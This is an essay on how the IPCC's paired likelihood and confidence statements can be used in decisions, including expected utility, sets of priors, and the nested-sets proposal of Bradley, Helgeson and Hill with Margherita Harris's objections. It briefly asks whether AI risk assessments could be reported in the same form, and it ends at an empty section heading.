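# Using IPCC confidence and likelihood statements in decisions, and whether AI risk assessments could be used the same way

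## What the IPCC reports about uncertainty, and what a decision rule needs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. It does no research of its own. In cycles of about seven years, its author teams review the published literature and report what scientists know about the causes and effects of climate change and the options for responding to it. The 195 member governments then approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Much of the knowledge is uncertain, so the authors attach standard terms to their findings. Some terms give a range of probabilities, and others rate the evidence behind a finding.

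Anyone acting on an IPCC finding that states both a likelihood and a confidence level has to decide how to use the two. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, point out that standard decision theory gives no role to confidence. They propose reading the two together as nested sets of probabilities and relying on a larger set when more is at stake. Bodies that assess AI risks also have to report on thin and disputed evidence, which raises the question of whether they could report their findings in a form that suits the same method.

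### The two scales

The IPCC's present terms date from November 2010. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave authors two measures of certainty, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the IPCC's word for a probability range that authors choose from a fixed menu. The menu has seven standard terms and three more for occasional use:

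| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (occasional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (occasional) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (occasional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, and their edges are deliberately fuzzy. "Likely" covers everything from about 66% up to certainty, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should give a narrower range or a full probability distribution when they know enough to do so, though Bradley and colleagues observe that the fifth assessment report (AR5, 2013–14) rarely gave full distributions. "About as likely as not" means that authors judge the chances to be roughly even, and they may not use it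 to mean that they do not know.

Confidence is a rating in words that authors reach in two steps. They first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for combining them, so two teams may assign different levels to the same combination, as long as confidence increases with evidence and agreement. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings without a confidence level.

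Mastrandrea and colleagues add that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so high confidence does not mean 80% or any other figure. The scale is therefore ordinal, and a reader learns that authors are more confident in one finding than in another, but not how much more.

The guidance led authors to expect that most findings would carry either a confidence rating or a likelihood rating, but many carry both. For example, Bradley and colleagues quote an AR5 finding, made with medium confidence, that 1983 to 2012 was "likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1400 years" in the Northern Hemisphere. The IPCC authors put the probability at 66% or more and rate the support for that judgement as middling. The sixth assessment report (AR6, 2021–23) also gives both ratings for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the long-run warming that follows a doubling of atmospheric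 carbon dioxide. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) lists the findings. The best estimate is 3°C. ECS is likely between 2.5 and 4°C and virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, both with high confidence. It is very likely below 5°C, but only with medium confidence, so the lowest confidence rating applies to the upper bound, where the most damaging outcomes lie.

Many IPCC likelihood statements have no stated confidence level. Their confidence is high or very high, because Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to omit only those two levels. Every IPCC likelihood therefore has a confidence level, written or implied, but when it is implied, readers cannot tell which of the two it is.

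### From the first guidance to the seventh assessment

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for the third assessment. It included a numerical confidence scale and terms for describing evidence and agreement. According to the book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022), chapter teams adapted the guidance as they saw fit, and only two of the three working groups used it.

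The guidance for the fourth assessment (IPCC, 2005) still defined confidence numerically. Very high confidence meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, high about 8 in 10, and medium about 5 in 10. A separate likelihood scale used nearly the same percentages as the current likelihood scale. The working groups chose among these scales according to the habits of their fields. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, in an external review of the IPCC, recommended that all three groups adopt Working Group III's qualitative ratings of evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues then removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

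Before that revision, a reader could try to combine the numerical confidence level with the stated probability. Suppose there is an 8 in 10 chance that experts are right to give an event a probability of 70%, and that its probability is 50% if they are wrong. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66%. The reader had to supply the 50%, which was already hard to justify. Since 2010, the reader would also have to supply the 8 in 10.

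The 2010 note also governed AR6. The IPCC does not appear to have formally decided whether to keep or replace it for the seventh assessment (AR7), now in preparation. The twelve cross-cutting topics that IPCC (2025) records from the December 2024 expert planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur do not include uncertainty language. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for two workshops in Reading that February still cites the 2010 note as the guidance on confidence. This document, which steering committee members wrote without IPCC endorsement, suggests that the note could be supplemented with guidance on particular lines of evidence. It proposes borrowing from GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, and refers to a working paper by Miersch and colleagues (2026), *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*.

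One task of the Reading workshop on methods of assessment was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. Such workshops cannot change the rules by themselves. The IPCC (2026) report on the other workshop, on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge, describes its results as "recommendations, not decisions". The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for 10 August to 2 October 2026, so any new scale would reach that draft's authors partway through their work.

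### Expected utility and sets of priors

The standard theory of rational choice tells a decision maker to pick the option with the highest expected utility. She lists the possible states of the world, gives each state *s* a probability *p*(*s*), and gives each outcome a utility *u*, a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of an option *f* is the average of the utilities it leads to, each weighted by its probability:

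EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

The sum runs over all the states, and *f*(*s*) is the outcome of choosing *f* when *s* is the true state. The probabilities represent what she believes, and the utilities represent what she values. A scientific report can help with the probabilities, but the utilities, as Bradley and colleagues note, should come from society or the policymaker.

For example, a town might be deciding whether to build a flood barrier. Building it lowers utility by 20 and prevents all damage, while a flood without it lowers utility by 100. The expected utility is −20 if the town builds and −100 × *p* if it doesn't, where *p* is the probability of a flood, so the town should build if *p* is above 20%. If experts call a flood "unlikely" (0–33%), the expected utility of not building lies anywhere between 0 and −33, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to build. If they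 call it "very unlikely" (0–10%), the expected utility of not building is at least −10, so the town should not build. A range settles the choice when all of it lies on one side of the threshold. Bradley and colleagues think such cases are rare.

On the Bayesian view, which is the orthodox one, the town must then use its own judgement to settle on one number, however little evidence it has. The main alternative is to use a set of priors. A prior assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and a set includes several priors because the evidence does not single one out. "Unlikely" translates easily into the set of all priors that give the flood a probability between 0 and 33%.

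Each prior in the set produces its own expected utility for each option, so the town still needs a rule for choosing when the best option depends on the prior. Averaging the expected utilities will not help those who want to depart from the Bayesian view, because averaging the results under priors of 10% and 30% gives the same result as a single prior of 20%. The town must also decide which priors to admit. If it admits every prior that the evidence does not strictly contradict, the ranges may become so wide that it ends up far too cautious, but if it admits very few, it is claiming knowledge it lacks.

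### Two urns and the weight of evidence

An example with two urns shows why someone might want to depart from a single probability. Both urns are large and contain red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws two balls from the first urn, putting each back after noting its colour, and gets one red and one black. She draws a million times from the second urn in the same way and gets 500,000 of each. Her best estimate of the chance that the next ball is red is one half for both urns.

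Still, she knows much more about the second urn. If she began by treating every proportion of red as equally probable, then after two draws from the first urn she can be 90% sure only that its share of red lies between about 13.5% and 86.5%. For the second urn, the same calculation gives 49.92% to 50.08%. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "weight of evidence" for how much evidence supports a judgement. The weight is far greater for the second urn, although the balance of the evidence, or which way it points, is the same for both.

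She is offered a ticket for each urn. Each ticket costs 49 and pays 100 if the next ball from that urn is red, with both amounts in units of utility. The expected gain is 1 for either ticket, so a Bayesian has no reason to prefer one to the other. If she treats the two intervals as sets of priors, the expected gain ranges from about −35.5 to +37.5 for the first urn and from 0.92 to 1.08 for the second. A cautious person might well buy the second ticket and refuse the first.

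Many people would also rather bet on the well-sampled urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single set of probabilities can fit this pattern, which is similar to one the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Preferring the well-sampled urn for a bet on red implies that red has a probability below one half in the other urn, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black. The two probabilities then add up to less than one, but they should add up to exactly one because every ball is either red or black.

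Hill concludes that Bayesianism gives weight of evidence no role in choice. That is right for a bet that a Bayesian must accept or decline immediately, but too strong when she can learn more first. One more red ball would raise her estimate for the first urn from 50% to 60% and barely change her estimate for the second, so she may pay for another draw from the first urn but not from the second. Climate policy involves both situations, since governments can fund research but cannot delay every decision until the results are in.

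The urns illustrate the evidence part of IPCC confidence. Bradley and colleagues illustrate the agreement part with two groups of coin experts. Everyone in the first group puts the chance of heads at one half, while the second group is split evenly between experts who are certain of heads and experts who are certain of tails. Someone who must give a single probability might say one half in both cases, but could reasonably trust that number more in the first.

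### Broome's advice

The philosopher John Broome accepts that climate policy lacks firm probabilities but thinks that policymakers should still use expected value theory. In a 2012 passage that Bradley and colleagues quote, he calls it a mistake to give up the theory, which he considers "very well founded", and advises readers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

The theory has serious arguments in its favour. Anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with some probability function, and people whose betting odds break the laws of probability can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The theory also separates beliefs from values and provides a method for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. Anyone proposing a rival theory has to show that it has these advantages too, or explain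 why it does not need them.

Critics reply that doing one's best may amount to guessing. In the flood example, a town would build the barrier if it read "unlikely" as 25% but not if it read it as 10%, and the experts' finding gives no reason to prefer either reading. Bradley and colleagues think policymakers may reasonably refuse to base a decision on such guesses, especially when the stakes are high.

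On confidence, Broome's side can reply that a good Bayesian adjusts a weakly supported estimate before using it. If the IPCC reports with only medium confidence that climate sensitivity is very likely below 5°C, she may give higher values a probability of 12% or 15% instead of the stated maximum of 10%. This is sensible, but the IPCC does not say how large the adjustment should be, so two careful readers could make quite different ones.

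Without some such adjustment, the paired finding does not fit the formula. To calculate an expected utility, she needs one probability for warming above 5°C, but the IPCC gives a range from 0 to 10%. The formula also has no term for "medium" confidence. A set of priors can represent the range but not the confidence level, because a prior is either in the set or out of it, while confidence, as Hill stresses, comes in degrees.

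## How paired likelihood and confidence statements become nested sets of probabilities

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill solve this problem with a separate set of priors for each confidence level. Their reasons become clear when one tries to calculate with AR5's findings on climate sensitivity.

### A conflict in the AR5 findings

Bradley and colleagues take three of these findings as their main example. AR5 states with high confidence that ECS is likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C and extremely unlikely to be below 1°C, and with medium confidence that it is very unlikely to be above 6°C. These findings draw on the warming observed so far, reconstructions of past climates, and climate models ranging from simple to very complex. A natural reading of the ratings is that this evidence is strong for low and middling values of ECS and weaker for the highest ones.

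Subtraction reveals a problem with this reading. If the probability of 1.5–4.5°C is at least 66%, the probability of values above 6°C is at most 34%, which the IPCC calls "unlikely" (0–33%, with rounding). The 2010 guidance also says that if one outcome is likely, every alternative is unlikely. Because this conclusion follows by arithmetic from a high-confidence statement, it should have at least as much confidence. AR5 therefore seems committed to high confidence that values above 6°C are unlikely, although it reported only medium confidence in its statement about those values.

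Likewise, a 0–10% chance that ECS is above 6°C means a 90–100% chance that it is 6°C or below. The medium-confidence finding is therefore also about low and middle values, for which the authors had reported high confidence.

### Why rating confidence first does not help

*The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011) advises author teams to settle on a confidence level before asking whether the evidence allows a probability. The IPCC kept this step-by-step process for AR6.

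A team that follows the order literally has to rate its confidence before it assigns a probability. The rating can then depend only on the outcome, such as ECS above 6°C, and each outcome can have only one rating. But the AR5 findings lead to two ratings for that outcome, medium confidence that its probability is at most 10% and high confidence that it is at most 34%.

The team could avoid the conflict by using one confidence level for every range of ECS. With medium confidence throughout, the derived statement would also have medium confidence. But readers would no longer learn that the evidence is better for the middle of the range than for the upper end. Alternatively, the team could deny that a conclusion has the same confidence as the finding it follows from. But then nobody would know how much confidence to place in a result calculated from the findings, such as a planner's calculation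 from AR5 that ECS has at most a 34% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

The guidance is less rigid than its sequence of steps suggests. Mastrandrea and colleagues define confidence as confidence in the validity of a finding, and a finding can include a probability. They also allow probabilities with lower confidence when authors understand some aspects of a topic better than others. AR5 therefore followed the guidance when it used two confidence levels for ECS, but the guidance doesn't explain how findings at different confidence levels fit together.

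### Confidence in a probability statement

Bradley and colleagues attach the confidence level to the whole probability statement. They read AR5 as expressing medium confidence that the probability of ECS above 6°C is at most 10%. AR5 could also have expressed high confidence that the same probability is at most 34%, without contradiction. Hill therefore recommends that authors report their confidence in a likelihood assessment, instead of settling their confidence before they assess the likelihood.

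The wider range deserves at least as much confidence as the narrower one, because a probability that is at most 10% is also at most 34%. It may well deserve more, because some studies too imprecise to support the 10% limit may still support the 34% limit, and experts who disagree about the 10% limit may agree about the 34% limit. A team can therefore raise its confidence without new research by widening the range, or narrow the range by accepting less confidence.

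Taken to the extreme, this produces useless statements, such as complete confidence that a probability lies between 0 and 100%. The IPCC's guidance for the fourth assessment told authors not to trivialise statements to increase their confidence, although "confidence" had a numerical meaning at the time. According to Bradley and colleagues, IPCC authors have no guidance on how to balance precision against confidence.

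*Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill 2019) illustrates the trade-off with an urn like the earlier one with only two draws. Someone may believe with low confidence that the probability of drawing black is exactly one half, and with the highest confidence that it is between 1% and 99%. If she had to describe her beliefs with a single set of priors, she would have to choose one half, the 1% to 99% range, or something in between. With a confidence level for each statement, she can report both.

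New research can also raise confidence in a statement without changing it. The IPCC's first three assessment reports gave the same 1.5–4.5°C range for ECS as AR5, but based on far fewer studies. A higher confidence level can show readers how much the evidence had grown by 2013, which the range alone does not.

### Nested sets and rings

To turn this idea into mathematics, start with all the possible priors for a quantity. For ECS, each prior is a curve that spreads a total probability of 100% over the possible values. A probability statement corresponds to the set of priors that agree with it. "ECS is very unlikely to be above 6°C", for instance, corresponds to the set

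{*p* : *p*(ECS > 6°C) ≤ 0.10}

Each confidence level then has its own set of priors. Authors hold a statement at a given level if it is true under every prior in that level's set. Their probability range for an event at that level runs from the lowest to the highest probability of the event under those priors.

The sets must lie one inside the other:

*L*(low) ⊆ *L*(medium) ⊆ *L*(high) ⊆ *L*(very high)

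The symbol ⊆ means that every prior in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The sets are nested because anyone who holds a statement with high confidence also holds it with at least medium confidence, a principle Hill calls "lifting". Priors in the medium-confidence set must therefore agree with both the high-confidence and the medium-confidence statements. The extra requirements can remove priors but not add them.

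The larger set goes with the higher confidence because, as a set grows, fewer statements hold under every prior in it. Authors can be most confident in the statements that still hold under every prior in a very large set.

The nested sets can also be used to compare a person's confidence in two statements. In Hill's definition, she is at least as confident in *P* as in *Q* if *P* holds in every set in her family in which *Q* holds. The definition only ranks statements, which suits the IPCC's ordinal confidence scale.

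Bradley and colleagues give an example about whether it will rain tomorrow. It has four confidence levels:

| Confidence level | Probability of rain in the nested set | Probabilities that this level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Second | 30–70% | 30–40% and 60–70% |
| Third | 10–90% | 10–30% and 70–90% |
| Highest | 0–100% | 0–10% and 90–100% |

The forecaster's best estimate is that the chance of rain is between 40 and 60%. She is more confident that it is between 30 and 70%, and more confident still that it is between 10 and 90%. The right-hand column divides the same priors into separate rings, and each prior belongs to exactly one ring. Bradley and colleagues call this a confidence partition. If *L*₀ is the smallest set, *L*₁ the next, and so on, the rings are

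*P*₀ = *L*₀ and *P*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ − *L*ᵢ₋₁ for *i* > 0

Each ring after the first contains the priors that the forecaster rules out at one confidence level but not at the next level up. Joining the rings from the centre outwards recovers the nested sets, so the two forms contain the same information. The rings are perhaps closer to how an author team works. We can think of its members as sorting the possible curves for ECS into tiers as they debate the evidence, from the most plausible to those that the research more or less excludes.

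Simpler ways of representing beliefs are special cases of a nested family of sets. A family with only one set is an ordinary set of priors, and if that set contains only one prior, that prior is a Bayesian's single probability function.

### From published findings to sets

Bradley and colleagues also explain how to build nested sets from the IPCC's findings on one quantity. The smallest set contains only priors that agree with every finding, whatever its confidence level. Priors in the next set need not agree with the findings at the lowest confidence level, and each larger set drops one more level. For ECS in AR5, priors in the medium-confidence set have to agree with all three findings, while priors in the high-confidence set have to agree only with the two high-confidence findings.

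Under this procedure, a group of findings is consistent if at least one family of nested sets fits them all. The priors in the smallest set must agree with every finding, so the test is whether any single prior can agree with them all. The AR5 findings pass this test. For example, they all agree with a prior that gives 90% probability to values between 1.5 and 4.5°C, 8% to values between 4.5 and 6°C, and 2% to values above 6°C.

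Suppose, however, that another chapter had reported with medium confidence that ECS was more likely than not above 4.5°C. No prior can give more than 50% to values above 4.5°C and at least 66% to values between 1.5 and 4.5°C, because the total would exceed 100%. Either finding might look reasonable to someone who read only one of the chapters.

A milder problem arises when a team reports a wider range with less confidence. Suppose it gives an outcome a probability of 0–10% with high confidence and 0–33% with medium confidence. Some priors are consistent with both findings, but the second adds nothing, because a range that holds with high confidence also holds with medium confidence. A reviewer who saw such a pair would have good reason to ask what the team meant by its confidence levels.

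### The AR6 findings on climate sensitivity

AR6 narrowed the likely range for ECS to 2.5–4°C, again with high confidence. Allan, Arias and colleagues' *Summary for Policymakers* gives the very likely range as "between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence)", so the two ends have different confidence levels. Hill treats the upper end as a separate finding. The finding that ECS is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C comes from the underlying chapter. The chapter gives no confidence level for it, but Hill lists it as high confidence.

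On Hill's reading, a prior belongs in the high-confidence set if it gives at least 66% to values between 2.5 and 4°C, at most 10% to values below 2°C and at most 1% to values below 1.5°C. To be in the medium-confidence set as well, it must also give at most 10% to values above 5°C. Here are three invented priors, none of which gives more than 1% to values below 2°C:

| Prior | Below 2.5°C | 2.5–4°C | 4–5°C | Above 5°C | Belongs to |
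|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 70% | 11% | 4% | Both sets |
| B | 10% | 68% | 7% | 15% | High-confidence set only |
| C | 20% | 50% | 15% | 15% | Neither set |

Prior B is outside the medium-confidence set because it gives too much probability to values above 5°C, but it is in the high-confidence set because it is consistent with every high-confidence finding. Prior C gives only 50% probability to the likely range, which conflicts with a high-confidence finding, so it belongs to neither set.

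The chance that ECS exceeds 5°C is therefore 0–10% with medium confidence and 0–34% with high confidence. The 34% comes from priors that give exactly 66% to the likely range of 2.5–4°C and the remaining 34% to values above 5°C. Someone who requires high rather than medium confidence has to allow for a much larger chance of extreme warming, but the chance that ECS is in the likely range is 66–100% at both levels.

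These upper limits may be too high, because the AR6 ranges can be read another way. A note to one of the report's figures on ECS describes a very likely range as running from 5% to 95%, which leaves 5% beyond each end. This convention makes sense because if 10% could lie below 2°C and another 10% above 5°C, only 80% would be left in between, which is too little for a very likely range. On this reading, there is medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 5°C is at most 5%.

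If the probability outside the likely range is also split equally between values above and below it, values above 4°C have a probability of about 17%. The chance of exceeding 5°C is then at most 17% with high confidence, instead of 34%. Prior B, which gives values above 4°C a probability of 22%, would no longer belong in the high-confidence set. This reading halves both upper limits, so anyone who builds sets from these findings should state which reading they use.

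Hill offers a web tool that builds the sets from confidence statements like these. It detects inconsistent statements and draws a diagram called a p-box for each confidence level. A p-box has two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity lies below each possible value. On Hill's reading of AR6, the lower curve at 5°C would be at 90% for medium confidence and 66% for high confidence, and the upper curve would be at 100% for both.

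The diagrams are useful for comparing levels, but they leave out some of the information in the sets, so the sets are safer to use for further calculations. In the high-confidence diagram, the probability of an ECS below 2.5°C would run from 0 to 34%, and the probability of an ECS below 4°C from 66 to 100%. These limits alone imply only that the probability of 2.5–4°C is at least 66 − 34 = 32%, whereas the finding puts it at 66% or more.

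Analysts can apply the usual methods for sets of priors separately at each confidence level. If a calculation uses a high-confidence finding and a medium-confidence finding, lifting lets them treat both as medium-confidence and give the result medium confidence.

### What the findings leave open

The published findings limit which priors each set can contain but do not fully determine the sets. The high-confidence set for AR6 described above is the largest one that fits the findings. It includes priors that give a 34% chance to an ECS above 10°C, since no high-confidence finding excludes them. AR6 would presumably have rejected such priors as absurd, and a smaller set without them would fit the findings just as well.

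The choice of curves can make a large difference to the range of probabilities. Bradley and colleagues illustrate the AR5 findings with a small family of curves they made up. The medium-confidence set has only two curves, one with almost no probability above 6°C and the other with just under 10%. The high-confidence set adds several more, the highest of which puts 20% above 6°C. In this family, the chance of exceeding 6°C is therefore 0–20% with high confidence. The published findings alone would allow up to 34%, so the 20% limit comes entirely from the choice of curves.

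To determine a single family, IPCC authors would need to compare their confidence in every pair of probability statements, which they don't do. They never assess some subjects, such as next week's rain in London. On the subjects they do assess, they may report medium confidence that an outcome is likely without indicating how confident they are that it is more likely than not. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who works with one particular family is adding confidence assessments that IPCC authors did not provide.

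Using the largest sets minimizes these additions, but a cautious decision maker may then base her choice on a prior that no climate scientist would defend. If she uses smaller sets, she must decide herself which priors are too implausible to include, although the IPCC's authors are much better placed to judge that. It would help if they reported probability ranges for the same outcome at two or more confidence levels. Bradley and colleagues recommend this but had found no examples in the IPCC's reports.

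The problem is worst at very high confidence, a rating that neither the AR5 findings discussed here nor the AR6 summary gives to any probability for ECS. The very-high-confidence set has to contain the high-confidence set, but it could be only slightly larger or could include every possible prior. The chance that ECS exceeds 5°C might therefore be 0–35% or 0–100%. The AR6 finding that ECS is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C may be a partial exception, because it has no stated confidence level and such findings could have very high confidence. Even then, it would limit only the chance of low values. Policymakers might want to know how little scientists can say with very high confidence about high values, but they cannot learn it from these findings.

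Findings about two different outcomes raise a further difficulty. Suppose one group of authors has high confidence that low rainfall is likely, and another has high confidence that low temperatures are likely. If both groups mean the same thing by high confidence, every prior in the high-confidence set gives each outcome a probability of at least 66%, so the statement "low rainfall is likely and low temperatures are likely" also has high confidence.

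Low rainfall and low temperatures can each be likely even if the combination is not. A prior could give 32% to the combination, 34% to low rainfall alone and 34% to low temperatures alone, so that each outcome has a probability of 66%. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of the combination would be about 44%, but the findings do not establish independence. They imply with high confidence only that the probability of the combination is between 32% and 100%. A farmer whose crop fails only when it is both dry and cold therefore needs an assessment of the two together.

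Bradley and colleagues expect some people to find these implications implausible. One reason for doubt is that the model lets authors combine any number of high-confidence statements without losing confidence, which is not how people usually reason. An author may be highly confident in each of 50 findings and still expect at least one to be wrong. If high confidence meant a 90% chance of being right, and the findings were independent, the chance that all 50 were right would be about 0.5%. The IPCC's scale does not define confidence levels as probabilities, so this calculation does not apply directly, but it shows why someone might be less confident in the whole list than in any one finding.

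Each additional high-confidence finding can remove priors from the high-confidence set, but the set is still labeled high-confidence however many findings go into it. With the handful of findings on ECS, the effect is probably small. If an analysis combines dozens of findings, the set could become too small to deserve that label, depending on what it means to be highly confident in a set of priors.

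## What the probabilities in the nested sets stand for

The meaning of high confidence in a set of priors depends on what the probabilities in each prior stand for. If a prior gives ECS a 9% chance of exceeding 6°C, the 9% could be a chance in the world, like the chance that a loaded die lands on six. It could be somebody's degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. It could also be the output of a statistical method that nobody has to believe. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, restated the proposal for a climate journal without choosing among these interpretations. They call likelihoods "the scientific estimate of chances", which suggests chances in the world, but they also write of sets "collectively representing authors' uncertainty", which suggests beliefs.

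In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, the philosopher Margherita Harris argues that using nested sets requires choosing what the probabilities in them stand for, and that every choice causes problems. She concludes that the IPCC should not adopt nested sets. She had already examined the framework's ambiguities in her doctoral thesis, *Conceptualizing uncertainty* (2021).

### Chances in the world

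Suppose a coin is bent and nobody knows by how much. Its chance of landing heads is a fact about the coin, and experts may be confident that this chance lies between 40 and 60%. Each prior is then a hypothesis about the true chance, and confidence in a set is the credence that it contains the true chance. Harris considers this reading coherent, and the IPCC could use it to define its confidence levels, such as by requiring a credence of 80% for high confidence. But that would bring back the numerical definitions that the IPCC removed in 2010. A Bayesian would also no longer need the sets, because they could use those credences to average the possible chances into a single probability.

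Harris's own objection is that reading likelihoods as objective chances misdescribes climate science. No random process sets the value of ECS. Its published distributions are wide because scientists know too little about past aerosol pollution, have a short instrumental record, and can reconstruct ancient climates only roughly. Many studies repeat a calculation with inputs drawn from probability distributions, which the researchers often acknowledge are subjective. The spread in the results therefore reflects incomplete knowledge. Harris also cites the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who argued in 2018 that this reading misunderstands climate science, where objective chances often play little or no part.

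This seems right for ECS, but it is less clear for quantities such as the number of storms next year, which would vary even if scientists knew the climate system very well. Harris accepts that the proposal might work in theory where an objective reading is available, but most of the examples Bradley and colleagues rely on are about ECS.

### Beliefs based on all the evidence

Harris finds it more plausible that the priors are credences. On this reading, each prior is a complete set of beliefs the authors could hold after considering all the available evidence. There are several priors because the authors may be unsure which probabilities to start from before seeing the data, or how much weight to give each line of evidence.

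Her practical objection is that authors rarely have a collection of credence functions to sort. Each function has to combine every relevant line of evidence, and hardly anyone has tried to produce even one. ECS is the best case, since scientists have estimated its probabilities for decades and physics limits its possible values. They have no comparable history of estimating probabilities for monsoon or hurricane rainfall, although these may matter more to most planners.

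Even with a full collection of functions, authors would need a reason to place some nearer the centre than others. For example, they might have to judge whether a function based on an unusual starting distribution is more plausible than one that drops the assumption that two lines of evidence are independent. Harris knows of no attempt, in the literature on sets of probabilities or in applied Bayesian statistics, at a principled ranking of functions that are all consistent with the evidence. She thinks this is because the task is difficult.

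She overstates the gap a little. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that decision makers rank probability distributions by their "epistemic reliability", meaning how well the available information supports them. But they gave no general method for measuring it, so an author team using their proposal would still have to rely on judgement. IPCC authors already do this when they choose between medium and high confidence without a formula. The lack of a criterion is therefore a weakness of both the nested sets and the confidence scale they are meant to clarify.

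### Confidence as weight of evidence

Helgeson and colleagues say that confidence, when it accompanies a likelihood, expresses "something like" Keynes's weight of evidence, in which they include the quantity, quality and diversity of the evidence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* makes a similar distinction, treating IPCC likelihoods as direct uncertainty about a fact and confidence as indirect uncertainty about the underlying science.

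Harris replies that weight of evidence cannot distinguish the sets. If every prior reflects all the available evidence, the smallest and largest sets rest on the same evidence, so they should have the same weight and the same confidence level.

She sees only one way to give the levels different weights, which is to use more of the evidence at each higher level. Authors would calculate a set from a small part of the evidence for low confidence, add more evidence and recalculate for medium confidence, and so on. She sees little point in this, and the resulting sets need not be nested. Because extra evidence tends to narrow the range of reasonable beliefs, the sets might well shrink as confidence rises, whereas the proposal requires them to widen.

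The argument assumes that weight belongs to a set, whereas Helgeson and colleagues assign confidence to statements. The same evidence can support one statement better than another. A blurred photograph of a man beside a door may be good evidence that he is over 1.60 metres tall but poor evidence that he is over 1.80. Similarly, the research on ECS may support the 34% limit on extreme values better than the 10% limit.

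So this objection does not rule out the nested sets, but the comparison with Keynes needs correcting. In the proposal, confidence in a given statement rises with the amount of evidence, which is close to Keynes's idea. But confidence also rises when the statement becomes less precise, even if the evidence stays the same. Harris notices this second effect in Hill's urn example and takes it as a sign that his account is confused, though it looks more like a poor choice of name. She adds that scholars have found at least two notions of weight in Keynes, neither of which includes the quality or diversity of evidence.

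### Sets filled with published distributions

If authors cannot produce the priors themselves, they could take them from the literature. Harris suspects that Bradley and colleagues had this in mind in 2017. They gave their example curves for ECS a lognormal shape, and justified the choice in a footnote on the grounds that most observational studies find distributions of roughly that shape.

She objects that most published distributions use only part of the evidence. One study may rely on warming since the nineteenth century and another on the last ice age. Neither distribution represents what anyone believes about ECS overall, including the people who published it.

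For example, suppose two studies use independent evidence, and each begins with even odds that ECS is above or below 4°C. Each finds its own evidence four times as probable if ECS is below 4°C, so each reports a 20% chance that it is above. The combined evidence is sixteen times as probable if ECS is below 4°C, so someone who has read both studies should put the chance that it is above at 1 in 17, or about 6%. A set that contains only the two published distributions gives 20% and leaves out the 6% answer. AR6 makes the same point about low values. If two independent lines of evidence each make an ECS below 2°C improbable, together they make it even less probable.

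One reviewer suggested to Harris that each distribution might be treated as the opinion of an expert who reasons imperfectly but is roughly right. This works better when the studies are competing attempts at the same complete task, and does not work when each study covers only part of it. This seems to be Harris's strongest objection, and it applies to anyone who fills the sets this way, whether an IPCC author or a consultant.

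### The reply from Bradley, Helgeson and Hill

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, attribute the criticism to two misunderstandings. The first is about trading precision for confidence, which they defend as legitimate. They blame opposition to it on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. The second is the belief that their proposal requires one particular procedure for producing confidence judgements. They say it does not, and add that AR6 used a version of that procedure anyway. The most likely example is sea-level rise, for which Kopp et al. describe how AR6 had to present both quantifiable and unquantifiable uncertainty.

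They are largely right about procedure. The 2018 paper requires only that findings be consistent with some family of nested sets, and according to the paper, checking this should take two sets at most. Authors can reach their findings as they do now, without sorting any curves, which removes most of Harris's practical objection. But anyone who uses the sets, such as a coastal planner who builds them from the published findings, needs to know what the priors in them mean, and the freedom to produce those priors in any way does not explain that.

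The charge of Bayesianism against Harris is only partly fair. Harris does write that the appropriate Bayesian approach is to combine all the evidence into a single credence function, which would make sets of any kind unnecessary. The IPCC has good reasons not to accept this, because its authors are a changing group with different starting points, and they write for governments whose starting points also differ. But Harris's point about partial evidence does not depend on using a single function. A set of credence functions can meet the same requirement if each one takes all the evidence into account.

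A Bayesian can also express doubt about an estimate without widening it into a range. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends giving the exact best guess and how far one would expect it to move after more thought, for example 0.37, give or take a factor of two after another hour. This is more informative than a phrase such as "fairly unlikely". However, IPCC authors would first have to agree on an exact number, and the evidence often does not allow that.

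### The 2020 synthesis of evidence on climate sensitivity

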